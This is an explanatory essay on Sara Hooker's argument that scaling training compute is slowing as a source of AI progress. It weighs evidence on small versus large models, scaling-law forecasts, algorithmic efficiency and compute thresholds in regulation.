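# Sara Hooker's "On the Slow Death of Scaling" and the case against compute-centric AI progress

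## The essay and its argument

In the essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that building bigger AI models and training them on more data is becoming a less effective way to improve them. AI companies have relied largely on this method for more than a decade, and it takes ever more computing power. Small models now often outperform much larger ones, and much of the improvement comes from better data, better training methods and new ways of using a finished model. The argument matters outside computer science because companies have committed enormous sums to data centres on the opposite assumption, and lawmakers in the United States and Europe have used the computing power spent on training to decide which models deserve scrutiny.

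### From a policy essay to a thesis about the field

Hooker was a research scientist at Google Brain, now part of Google DeepMind, and earned her doctorate at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Sara Hooker*. In a 2020 essay, "The Hardware Lottery", she argued that ideas in AI often win because they suit the available chips and software, whatever their merit. In 2022 she became the first head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses. There she championed Aya, a family of fairly small models for languages that the leading systems handled badly.

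Hooker's argument about scaling began in a paper about law. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether governments can learn anything useful about a model's danger from the amount of computation behind it. She published the paper in July 2024, while at Cohere, after inviting criticism from colleagues with a range of views on the question. In *The changing space of optimization*, a 2025 talk to a machine-learning summer school in Lisbon, she gave the policy question one slide and spent most of her time on what researchers should do instead of building larger models. She asked the students what the biggest lever of progress would be "if scaling model size is slowly dying".

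Hooker used that phrase in the title of *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, which she posted on SSRN, a repository for research papers. Citations date it to 2025, and it was public by 26 January 2026, when Dubach (2026) discussed it from an investor's point of view in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Much of Hooker's paper comes from the 2024 essay, including the pairs of small and large models, the complaint about a "painfully simple formula", and the line from Alan Turing. In 2024 Hooker treated computation used after training mainly as a loophole in the law, but by 2025 she was presenting it as a research programme.

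By January 2026, Hooker had also founded a company based on this view. She left Cohere in 2025, as BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup* reported, and started Adaption Labs with Roy, a former Cohere colleague. The company rests on the idea that scaling language models has become an inefficient way to improve them, according to TechCrunch's *Why Cohere’s ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race*. It raised $50 million in seed funding, and Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million for her AI*, called it a significant bet against the industry's prevailing wisdom. Hooker told him the work has three pillars: data that AI systems generate as they need it, computation that varies with the difficulty of the problem, and interfaces that learn from the user. These closely match the three levers that her essay names as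 the future of the field. She held the view before she founded the company, but she now has a financial stake in it, and the large laboratories have a financial stake in the opposite view.

### Compute, loss and the bitter lesson

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A model's size is its number of parameters, so "8B" in a model's name means 8 billion parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a text. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) rather than operations per second.

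For a standard network a short approximation links the three:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more. A model with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Model size alone doesn't determine training compute. A model with 80 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens needs the same compute as one with 8 billion trained on 10 trillion.

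Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger run. A common form is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fitted constants are E, A, B, α and β. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. E remains however large the model and dataset become, because text is never fully predictable. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase.

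Diminishing returns are thus part of the scaling laws. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* illustrates this with a law that relates loss directly to compute. If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss, it grows only as the twentieth root of compute, so doubling accuracy would take about a million times as much compute. Supporters of scaling can accept this. They disagree with critics about whether the small reductions in loss still produce abilities worth the money, and whether the same money would achieve more elsewhere.

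The best-known case for scale is the "bitter lesson", which the computer scientist Rich Sutton set out in 2019. In Hooker's account, Sutton found that, over the history of the field, methods that use more compute had consistently beaten attempts to build human knowledge of a problem into a program. She calls this "a punch to the ego of every computer scientist". In Lisbon, Hooker quoted him as saying that in the long run only "the leveraging of compute" matters. Taken literally, that claim does not specify how many parameters a model should have, or whether the compute should go into training it or running it. Hooker is answering the version that the industry acted on, in which the lesson means larger models and larger training runs. Sutton does not champion that version himself. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported him saying that large language models cannot truly scale because they do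 not learn from experience in the world.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Across the texts, Hooker's case comes down to this:

1. Small models now often beat far larger ones.
2. Scaling laws predict loss. They do not reliably predict downstream performance, which is how well a model does the tasks people care about.
3. Data quality, algorithms and architecture set the return on each unit of compute.
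4. New levers lie outside the main training run, in computation at the time of use, in synthetic data that developers can steer, and in interfaces.

She concludes that training compute is a poor guide both to progress and to risk.

Hooker begins her case for the first premise by comparing pairs of models. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, a model from her own lab, outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. In Lisbon she added another Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, which outperformed a Llama model eleven times its size. She denies that these are isolated cases and points to two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

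The second premise concerns forecasting. A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know what a larger model will be able to do, and it cannot learn that from a predicted loss. When researchers try to forecast performance on actual tasks, Hooker writes, the results are often "murky or inconsistent". Researchers call abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models "emergent", and Dubach reports that in the later essay she treats the word as an admission that nobody knows what is coming. She also objects that many scaling "laws" are based on fewer than 100 data points, because each point is a trained model and training is expensive. She grants that there are exceptions, such as code generation, which has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. She also distinguishes using the laws to choose how much data to use in the next large run from using them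 to project several orders of magnitude ahead, which is what policymakers usually need.

Hooker's third premise, which she uses to explain the success of small models, is that the performance gained from compute depends on data quality, algorithms and architecture. If developers remove duplicated and poor text, a model can reach the same performance on fewer tokens and therefore with less compute. Hooker described work by her group in which models trained on as little as 30% of a dataset did better than models trained on all of it. The algorithms she lists include instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests; preference training, which uses human feedback; and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Architecture, the basic design of the network, limits the performance that more compute can achieve. Convolutional networks for images and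 transformers for language changed how much performance a given amount of compute could produce, and she expects a future design to do so again.

This argument rests on a claim that scaling is wasteful. Training minimises a model's average error. Common patterns dominate that average, so a network learns them early, and a small network can learn most of them. Additional parameters mostly go towards learning the rare and atypical examples, known as the long tail. Part of the evidence comes from removing parameters after training. Hooker told the Lisbon students that ResNet-50, an image classifier, loses only about 3% of its performance when researchers delete 90% of its weights, and experiments of this kind show that the damage falls on rare examples. A company that scales up therefore spends an enormous amount to learn a small share of the data, though that share may still matter a good deal.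 AI Engineer notes that Hooker's earlier research treated the harm compression does to underrepresented examples as a problem that average accuracy hides.

Hooker's fourth premise includes synthetic data as a way to make more of the examples that take a lot of compute to learn because they are rare. Researchers have usually taken a dataset as given, she argues, so a model had to train on large amounts of ordinary text before it learned anything unusual. Developers can now use one model to generate training examples for another. They can oversample whatever the natural data lacks, pick the best "teacher" model for each part of the dataset, and select for properties such as low toxicity.

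Another lever is inference-time compute, the computation a model does when somebody uses it. A system can write several answers and choose or combine the best, or reason at length before it replies. When her colleagues sampled up to five answers from a Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, its win rate improved by more than 10%. The last lever is the interface, which she discusses least. The aim is for a system to infer what users want from context and feedback, so that nobody needs to be an expert at writing prompts. DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the SSRN essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, lists the same three levers.

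Computation still matters in Hooker's argument. She told Kahn that inference compute gives "way more bang" than the compute spent on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. She thinks only the scaling of that stage is dying.

The argument about progress also applies to risk, because regulators who use compute to identify dangerous models assume that more compute brings more capability, and more capability more danger. If small models keep catching up with large ones, some dangerous models will fall below any fixed threshold. Compute also doesn't measure safety work. Hooker gives the example of two models with the same training FLOP, which a compute-based rule would put in the same class even if only one had received safety training. She accepts that size worsens some harms, since larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private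 data. But those effects appear far below the thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in the 2023 US executive order on AI. She therefore calls the thresholds "shortsighted" and proposes a moving threshold based on several measures.

Hooker concedes more to scaling than her title suggests. Scale, she writes, is "the most de-risked tool we have to unlock new gains", and it suits companies that plan by the quarter, because a bigger model is a safer proposal than an untried technique. She expected systems to keep growing, at least in the short term. In Lisbon she said that the largest models clearly rank higher on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing answers. By 2026 she had narrowed her thesis further. In the conference talk *Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, Hooker (2026) accepted that frontier models remain large and that smaller ones often learn from them. She also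 made a prediction that would be easier to refute than the claim of a slow death. She said that the leading laboratories would not increase the size of their pre-trained models by another factor of four under the current architecture.

### Scale and the research community

Hooker also blames the belief in scale for changes in her profession. The rising need for compute, according to a passage Dubach quotes from the SSRN essay, "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress", while industry laboratories stopped publishing to protect their commercial advantage. The reasons are mostly financial. When progress depends on very large training runs, only a few companies can afford to take part, and they have reason to keep expensive results secret.

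In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) make a related argument against the assumption that better performance is a product of greater scale. They describe a preference for scale that reinforces itself. A handful of benchmarks define the state of the art, and scale has become the preferred way to set records on them. They observe that reviewers then ask for large-scale experiments, so the preference shapes which questions researchers ask. This adds to Hooker's account by explaining how the preference could spread even among people who cannot afford to work at that scale.

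It is hard to say how much of the change comes from belief in scaling. Companies would have bought compute and guarded their results anyway if scaling had simply worked well and the products had been valuable. "Marginalized" is also too strong for research as a whole. According to the written account of Hooker's 2026 talk, Stanford's AI Index, which tracks where notable models come from, also shows that universities remain strong in highly cited research. They have largely lost their role in building the leading models.

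It is also unclear whether the end of scaling would restore academic researchers' position. In the SSRN essay, Hooker writes that less reliable gains from compute make the work of computer scientists "interesting again", and Dubach sees this as good news for researchers who were priced out. But Hooker had told the students in Lisbon that the new ways of making progress would widen the divide between universities and industry. If progress comes from systems that adapt to their users, the advantage goes to whoever controls the setting in which the systems are used, usually a company.

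## Model size, training compute and predictability

### Small models on the leaderboard

The broadest evidence that small models now beat large ones comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face scored thousands of openly released models on the same tests. Hooker split about two years of submissions into small and large models at 13 billion parameters. The average score of the best small model submitted each day rose from 38.59% to 77.15% over that period. She also plotted every larger model that scored below the best small one, and their number grew over time.

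Small models' scores rose substantially, and size can't explain the rise because the size limit stayed the same. The plot of large models beaten by small ones is weaker evidence. It compares the best small model with every large one, however poorly made, and the number of beaten models could grow simply because people submitted more large models. It also leaves out the large models that still scored higher.

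A daily winner can also be a fluke. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, cite a 1-billion-parameter model with "Benchmaxx" in its name that scored 83% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%. They did not investigate the cause, but note that an isolated high score can come from tuning a model to the test or from test questions leaking into its training data.

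The same researchers, who cite Hooker's later essay, redrew her chart for both versions of the leaderboard. The result depends heavily on the tests. On the first version, which Hooker used, scores levelled off while the leaderboard was still running. By the third of the four periods they examined, extra training compute brought little or no gain on five of the six tests. The exception was MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. They suspect the other tests were too old or their questions had leaked.

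The second version of the leaderboard uses harder tests. On these, small models often beat large ones at competition mathematics, but less often on MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU. Zhang and colleagues estimated the highest score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach at the start and end of the period their data covers. It rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The estimated benefit of a larger model also grew on both tests. Small models have improved enormously, as Hooker says, but larger models have kept an advantage on these tests.

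Leaked test questions are less likely to have affected some of Hooker's other evidence. In her Lisbon talk, she reported that Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model from her lab, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on a leaderboard run by the company Scale, which keeps its questions private. The leaderboard tested Aya's specialty, multilingual ability. She conceded that the largest models lead on Chatbot Arena, where the highest-ranked model of known size was DeepSeek-R1, with 685 billion parameters.

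### Separating size from compute

Hooker compares pairs of models by parameter count, but her conclusion is about compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. If a model's developer publishes that number, readers can estimate its training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, report that Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. That gives:

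6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Their own compute figure, 43,500 petaflop-days, agrees. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for one day. Meta says it trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the 8B model took at least 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper *BLOOM* (2022), from the BigScience research workshop, lists 176 billion parameters and 366 billion tokens, which implies about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

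| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 2 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Aya 23 8B | 8 billion | not published | unknown | unknown |

Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but used only about five times as much compute. BLOOM is also 22 times larger, yet it used roughly half as much compute, because Llama-3 8B trained on about 40 times as much text. If Llama-3 8B beats BLOOM, the model with more training compute has won, as a believer in scaling would expect. BLOOM's developers knew their model was short of data. When new scaling laws appeared during training, they added 25 billion tokens, but these were repeats because they had already used up their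 dataset.

The Falcon pair is better evidence for Hooker. Almazrouei and colleagues ranked Falcon 180B among the three best language models in the world in November 2023. Meta released Llama-3 8B five months later, and by Hooker's account it easily outperformed Falcon with a fifth of the training compute. She gives no scores for the pair and names no tests, so the margin is unclear. Even so, something other than training compute must have improved a good deal in those months to make up for the fivefold gap in compute, though that gap is much smaller than the 22-fold difference in size suggests.

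Her other pair, Aya 23 8B and BLOOM, can't be checked in this way. *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024), which Hooker co-wrote, gives no token count for pre-training. Aya 23 8B would have needed about 8 trillion tokens to match BLOOM's compute. Gemma 7B, a Google model used for comparison in the report, was trained on 6 trillion, so Aya 23 8B could plausibly have used either more or less compute than BLOOM.

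Their results don't include BLOOM either, so the support for Hooker's claim that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM is indirect. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues found in *Aya Model* that an earlier Aya model beat BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions, on most tasks. Aya 23 8B beat that earlier model in 82% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Hooker's claim is probably true, but it can't show that less compute beat more.

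Within a family of similarly built models, the larger ones do better. Aryabumi and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, which scored 58.2% on a multilingual version of MMLU, against 48.2% for the 8B model, and 53.7% against 36.6% on school mathematics. The three Falcon models, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters, averaged 60.8, 67.1 and 70.3 on a collection of language tasks. The 40B model took about four times as much compute to train as the 7B model and scored 6.3 points higher, while the 180B model took more than 15 times as much as the 40B model and scored 3.2 points higher.

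That steep fall in returns supports Hooker's complaint about cost, but the gains did not stop. Her pairs show that parameter count is a poor guide to performance when the models come from different years and developers. A developer with a fixed method can't use them to judge whether a larger training run would be worth the money.

### What the extra weights do

Hooker's argument about wasted weights starts from a single network, so it avoids the problem of comparing unlike models. Researchers train the network in full and then "prune" it by deleting the weights that seem to matter least. In a 2019 study, Hooker, Trevor Gale and Erich Elsen found that the image classifier ResNet-50 lost about 3% of its performance when 90% of its weights were removed. She noted on her slide that this holds only "for certain pruning methods". She also cited researchers who could predict 95% of a network's weights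 from a small set of them, and a comparison of image models in which one with nearly twice as many weights performed about two percentage points better.

Pruning happens after the full network has been trained, so it doesn't reduce the compute used for training. It reduces the storage the network needs and can reduce the compute needed to run it. It doesn't show that the removed nine-tenths of the weights were useless, because a network with a tenth of the weights might not have done as well if researchers had trained it at that size from the start.

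The 3% is also an average. If rare examples made up 5% of a test and accounted for the whole loss, a fall of three percentage points overall would mean a fall of 60 points on those examples. Hooker's own research suggests a similar pattern, since the damage she found fell mostly on rare examples.

Whether those weights are dispensable depends on which examples are in the tail. Some atypical examples are noise, such as a mislabelled photograph, and nobody benefits when a network memorises them. Others are real but unusual, such as a rare disease or a language with little text online, and an average score does not distinguish them from noise.

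Image classifiers also differ greatly from language models, whose users often ask about obscure things. The leaderboard results suggest that rare cases matter for language models. If extra weights mainly store what is rare, larger models should have their clearest advantage on tests of broad knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues found that advantage most persistent on MMLU-Pro. Hooker may well be right about what the additional weights learn, but her evidence is better at showing that adding weights is an inefficient way to learn rare things than that rare things are not worth learning.

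### Predicting performance on real tasks

Hooker's doubts about forecasting rest on irregular results from task to task, emergent abilities and scaling laws fitted to few models. The strongest support for the first of these came a year after her 2024 essay. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study whose authors had reported that performance scales reliably. They asked how often a simple curve could connect a model's skill at predicting text with its score on a task:

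y = a · exp(c · x) + b

Here y is the task score, x measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On some of the other 28, performance fell as models got larger, or rose and then fell. On others it stayed flat and then jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to use.

Small choices in the set-up could change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering test called CoQA. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when scores were plotted against how well the models predicted ordinary web text, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when the comparison used computer code instead. Lourie and colleagues also looked at ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three scaled differently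 in the two sets of experiments. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks on which improvement was regular enough to extrapolate. Scores can still rise with scale on other tasks, such as noisy ones or ones with a sudden jump. One of the irregular results came from a reading test that showed no trend in one group's experiments because the models were too similar in loss. The paper draws on only two projects, and it presents the unreliability as a problem with current practice that better methods might fix.

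Some of the sudden jumps come from the way researchers score a task. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If larger models raise the chance of getting each token right from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, and errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. The underlying skill improves steadily while the score seems to jump. A measure that gives partial credit would show the steady improvement. But scoring doesn't explain every case, and Lourie and colleagues note that some abilities stay emergent under other measures.

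Emergence is awkward evidence for Hooker because it also supports scaling. If abilities appear only above a certain size, forecasts from small models will fail, as she says, but larger models can also do things that smaller ones can't. In Lisbon, Hooker presented emergence as a point in favour of scaling, giving the example that instruction tuning helped models with unfamiliar tasks only above a certain size.

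Her complaint about small samples has a partial remedy. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how fast the model learns. They found no usable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. Small models are so sensitive to these settings that careless tuning can hide a real pattern.

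Using more runs did not make long forecasts reliable. The researchers fitted several laws, each to a separate set of 128 runs, and these agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales because small models give little information about E, the floor in the scaling law. This supports Hooker's distinction between short and long forecasts.

Lourie and colleagues also rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even when nobody can predict what those abilities will be. This no longer holds when the data changes. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore use loss to choose the better of two designs, but loss is much less useful for predicting whether a future model will be able to write malware.

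### Estimating the best attainable score

Zhang and colleagues estimate the best score that developers can expect after fine-tuning and other post-training, given a base model's pre-training compute. This is easier than predicting how a particular model will score. Their data cover about 5,000 existing models, mostly from the leaderboard, and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves.

For each test, they fit an S-shaped curve:

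q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the logarithm of the base model's training compute and q is the attainable score. The curve starts near y₀ and levels off near y₀ + L. Together, a and β determine where and how steeply it rises. β is constrained to be nonnegative, so the curve never falls as compute grows.

They fit the curve so that about 98% of the models lie below it, by penalising it 49 times as heavily for passing below a model as for passing the same distance above one. They chose the 98th percentile over the record score because a record depends on how many models people submit, and a single model like the "Benchmaxx" one could set it. For a base model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give attainable scores of 83% for following instructions, 54% for competition mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science questions.

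To test the method, they divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curves to one period and checked them against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of newer models that scored below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The predicted scores could be off by more than two points.

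This check is also easier to pass than it sounds. At most 100% of models can lie below a curve, so even an absurdly high one would miss the 98% target by only two points. Comparing the S-shaped curve with simpler methods is more informative. Across all six tests, its average error in coverage was 2.2%, against 3.6% for a flat ceiling that ignored compute. On a second measure, which also penalises a curve for being too high, the S-shaped curve's error was about a fifth lower than the flat ceiling's. Compute clearly helps to predict the best attainable score, but a forecast that ignored it would not have been terrible.

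Base models trained with more compute often scored below those trained with less, but the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. This may be why the two research groups seem to disagree. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that pre-trained models' scores on particular tasks were hard to predict. Zhang's group estimated how well many developers could make the same base models perform. Both findings can be right, and the second suggests that compute limits what later training can achieve.

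Mathematics was an exception, as newer models repeatedly scored above the old curve, so the score attainable with the same compute was rising. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated further models, released up to March 2026, the old curves were still upper limits on most tests, but the mathematics curve had moved up again, mainly at the high-compute end. There was little sign of a general improvement among models trained with less compute.

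That complicates the account of small models catching up, since the same researchers estimate that a 13-billion-parameter model can reach a mathematics score of 94%. The most likely explanation is that many of the best small models are now trained with a lot of compute, as Llama-3 8B was.

These results do not address Hooker's main objection to forecasting. She doubted forecasts for models trained with 100 or 1,000 times more compute than any in the data. The tests across time used only levels of compute that appeared in both the earlier and the later period, so they show that a curve fitted to one set of models can describe the next set at similar levels of compute.

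## Does better method replace compute or raise its value?

### Four meanings of a slow death

The claim that scaling is dying could mean any of four things:

- Loss is falling more slowly than scaling laws predict as training compute grows.
- Loss is falling as predicted, but models are no longer getting better at useful tasks.
- Models are still getting better at useful tasks, but the gains cost more than they are worth.
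- Larger training runs still help, but other things, such as better data, now contribute more.

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024) that measurements could refute the claim that error falls as a power law of compute. They think no measurement could refute the bolder claim that new abilities emerge as error falls, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. A sceptic's claim that new abilities have stopped appearing is just as hard to refute.

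High costs are no evidence that the scaling laws are failing. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote the Forethought essay, took his figure of a million times the compute for half the loss from a law that OpenAI published in 2020:

L ∝ C^−0.05

If loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11%. Ord adds that DeepMind's later "Chinchilla" scaling law implies even worse returns.

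He thinks the laboratories invested anyway because they could still afford training runs thousands of times larger than any before, and because a small gain in accuracy might be worth a lot of money. Hooker therefore has to show both that costs are rising and that developers can get the same improvement more cheaply in other ways.

### Cheaper routes to the same performance

Hooker's evidence on data comes from her group's experiment with 30% of a dataset (Marion et al., 2023). *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares better data with better model design. Patel and Han chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on every combination of recipe and text. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for the same change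 in recipe.

That supports Hooker's emphasis on data, at least for small models. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 70,000 times less than Llama-3 8B. Patel and Han suspect that strict filtering helps large models less because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Large models also need so much text that they would have to repeat a heavily filtered collection dozens of times. The experiment may also undervalue model design. Much of the research on design kept large training runs from breaking down, so its main contribution was to make more compute usable.

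Distillation can save even more, but only if someone has already trained a large model. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed for small models, but it also gives developers another reason to train large ones.

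Hooker also cites a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that post-training and inference-time methods can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute by a factor of 5 to 20. This factor is the method's "compute-equivalent gain". A developer with a small budget could use these methods to match a competitor who ignored them, but the competitor can usually adopt them too and regain the lead.

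### Separating methods from compute

The best-known estimate of how fast methods improve comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted scaling laws that allowed methods to improve over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months.

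Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that, by this estimate, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient over the period, while training compute grew about ten-million-fold. Researchers often multiply the two factors and call the result "effective compute". On a logarithmic scale, raw compute accounts for a little over 60% of the growth in effective compute.

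The estimate assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since called this "clearly false" in his review for Epoch AI. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, a statistical model can easily misattribute the effect of one to the other. Ho describes a critique by Parker Whitfill, who argued that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the paper found. Ho's best guess is now faster than the paper's estimate, at around 10-fold a year including post-training, but his 80% range runs from 2-fold to 50-fold.

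### Methods that work better at scale

Even a reliable figure for progress would leave open whether better methods make compute less valuable. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−a with an old method and as C^−b with a new one. To match the new method at compute C, a developer using the old one would need M times as much:

M = k · C^(b/a − 1)

Here k is a constant. If a and b are equal, the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Ten times as much compute removes the same proportion of the remaining loss as before, so the return on scaling hasn't changed. If b is larger than a, the method's advantage grows with compute, and each tenfold increase removes a larger proportion of the remaining loss than before.

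Gundlach and colleagues found this second pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for processing text. They trained small models of both types, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most later refinements to the transformer each cut compute by less than a factor of two, and the researchers saw little sign that those savings grew with scale.

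They then extended the curves to about 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the improvements they counted together made training 3,360 times more efficient. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule of increasing parameters and data in equal proportion. Both changes help more as compute grows. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms might have made training only about 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain the researchers attribute to a decade of better chips.

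If that is right, the transformer made compute more valuable, and the 22,000-fold gain does not mean that a small laboratory could now do what once took 22,000 times its budget. But the conclusion depends on extrapolated curves that, as Epoch AI points out, extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. They also ran no experiments on data or post-training, which Hooker expects to produce much of the progress.

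### What separates the leading models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) also addressed this question in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much each model's score on MMLU-Pro, the test of broad knowledge, depended on its training compute, release date and developer, and treated the remainder as specific to the model.

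Techniques shared across the industry became 7.5 times more efficient over the period, and some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. The compute needed for a modest score of 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Better methods have replaced a great deal of compute for anyone content with the performance of an earlier leading model.

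Compute mattered most at the frontier. GPT-4.5, the best model in the last part of the researchers' data, used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, the best in the first part. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

Their breakdown of the improvement is less favourable to scaling. They measure scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Scores rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. The added compute accounts for 2.9 and better methods for another 1.0, but factors specific to the two models subtracted 1.3. GPT-4.5 used its compute less effectively relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's.

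The larger models in their data also gained less from extra compute. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 among the major developers' smaller models and by 0.47 among the larger ones. At that lower rate, a 5,000-fold increase would add about 1.7, most of the rise but far from all of it. These figures are rough because each rate comes from only 61 models and the compute figures for many closed models are outside estimates. However, compute remained the main driver at the frontier when the researchers left those estimates out.

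The main analysis also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, they found that progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

### The case for compute

Supporters of scaling argue more broadly that compute also makes new methods possible. Samuel Albanie, who works on evaluating AI models, calls this argument the "Compute Theory of Everything". In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) recalls that he spent months designing specialised networks for computer vision, and that a simple system with far more pre-training compute beat them in early 2021.

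Albanie traces the theory to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated in 1976 that Stanford's computers were more than a million times slower than the human optic nerve. Moravec blamed this gap for much of the field's disappointing progress. He later wrote that the computers available to individual AI researchers had barely improved between about 1960 and 1990. When faster machines arrived, previously dismissed ideas began to work. Albanie expects the much larger data centres now on the way to have the same effect, and he sees no plateau coming.

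Gundlach and colleagues' findings fit this history. A method that helps only at scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without much compute may never discover its value. Hooker contrasts spending on compute with spending on ideas, but some spending on compute goes toward finding out which ideas work.

Moravec's history is weaker as a forecast because it comes from a period when researchers had far too little compute. It can't show how much a company gains from ten times more compute when it already has an enormous amount. Forethought's essay also allows that somebody may find a learning method with much better returns to scale. Such a discovery would prove Hooker right about the importance of new ideas and also make existing data centres more valuable.

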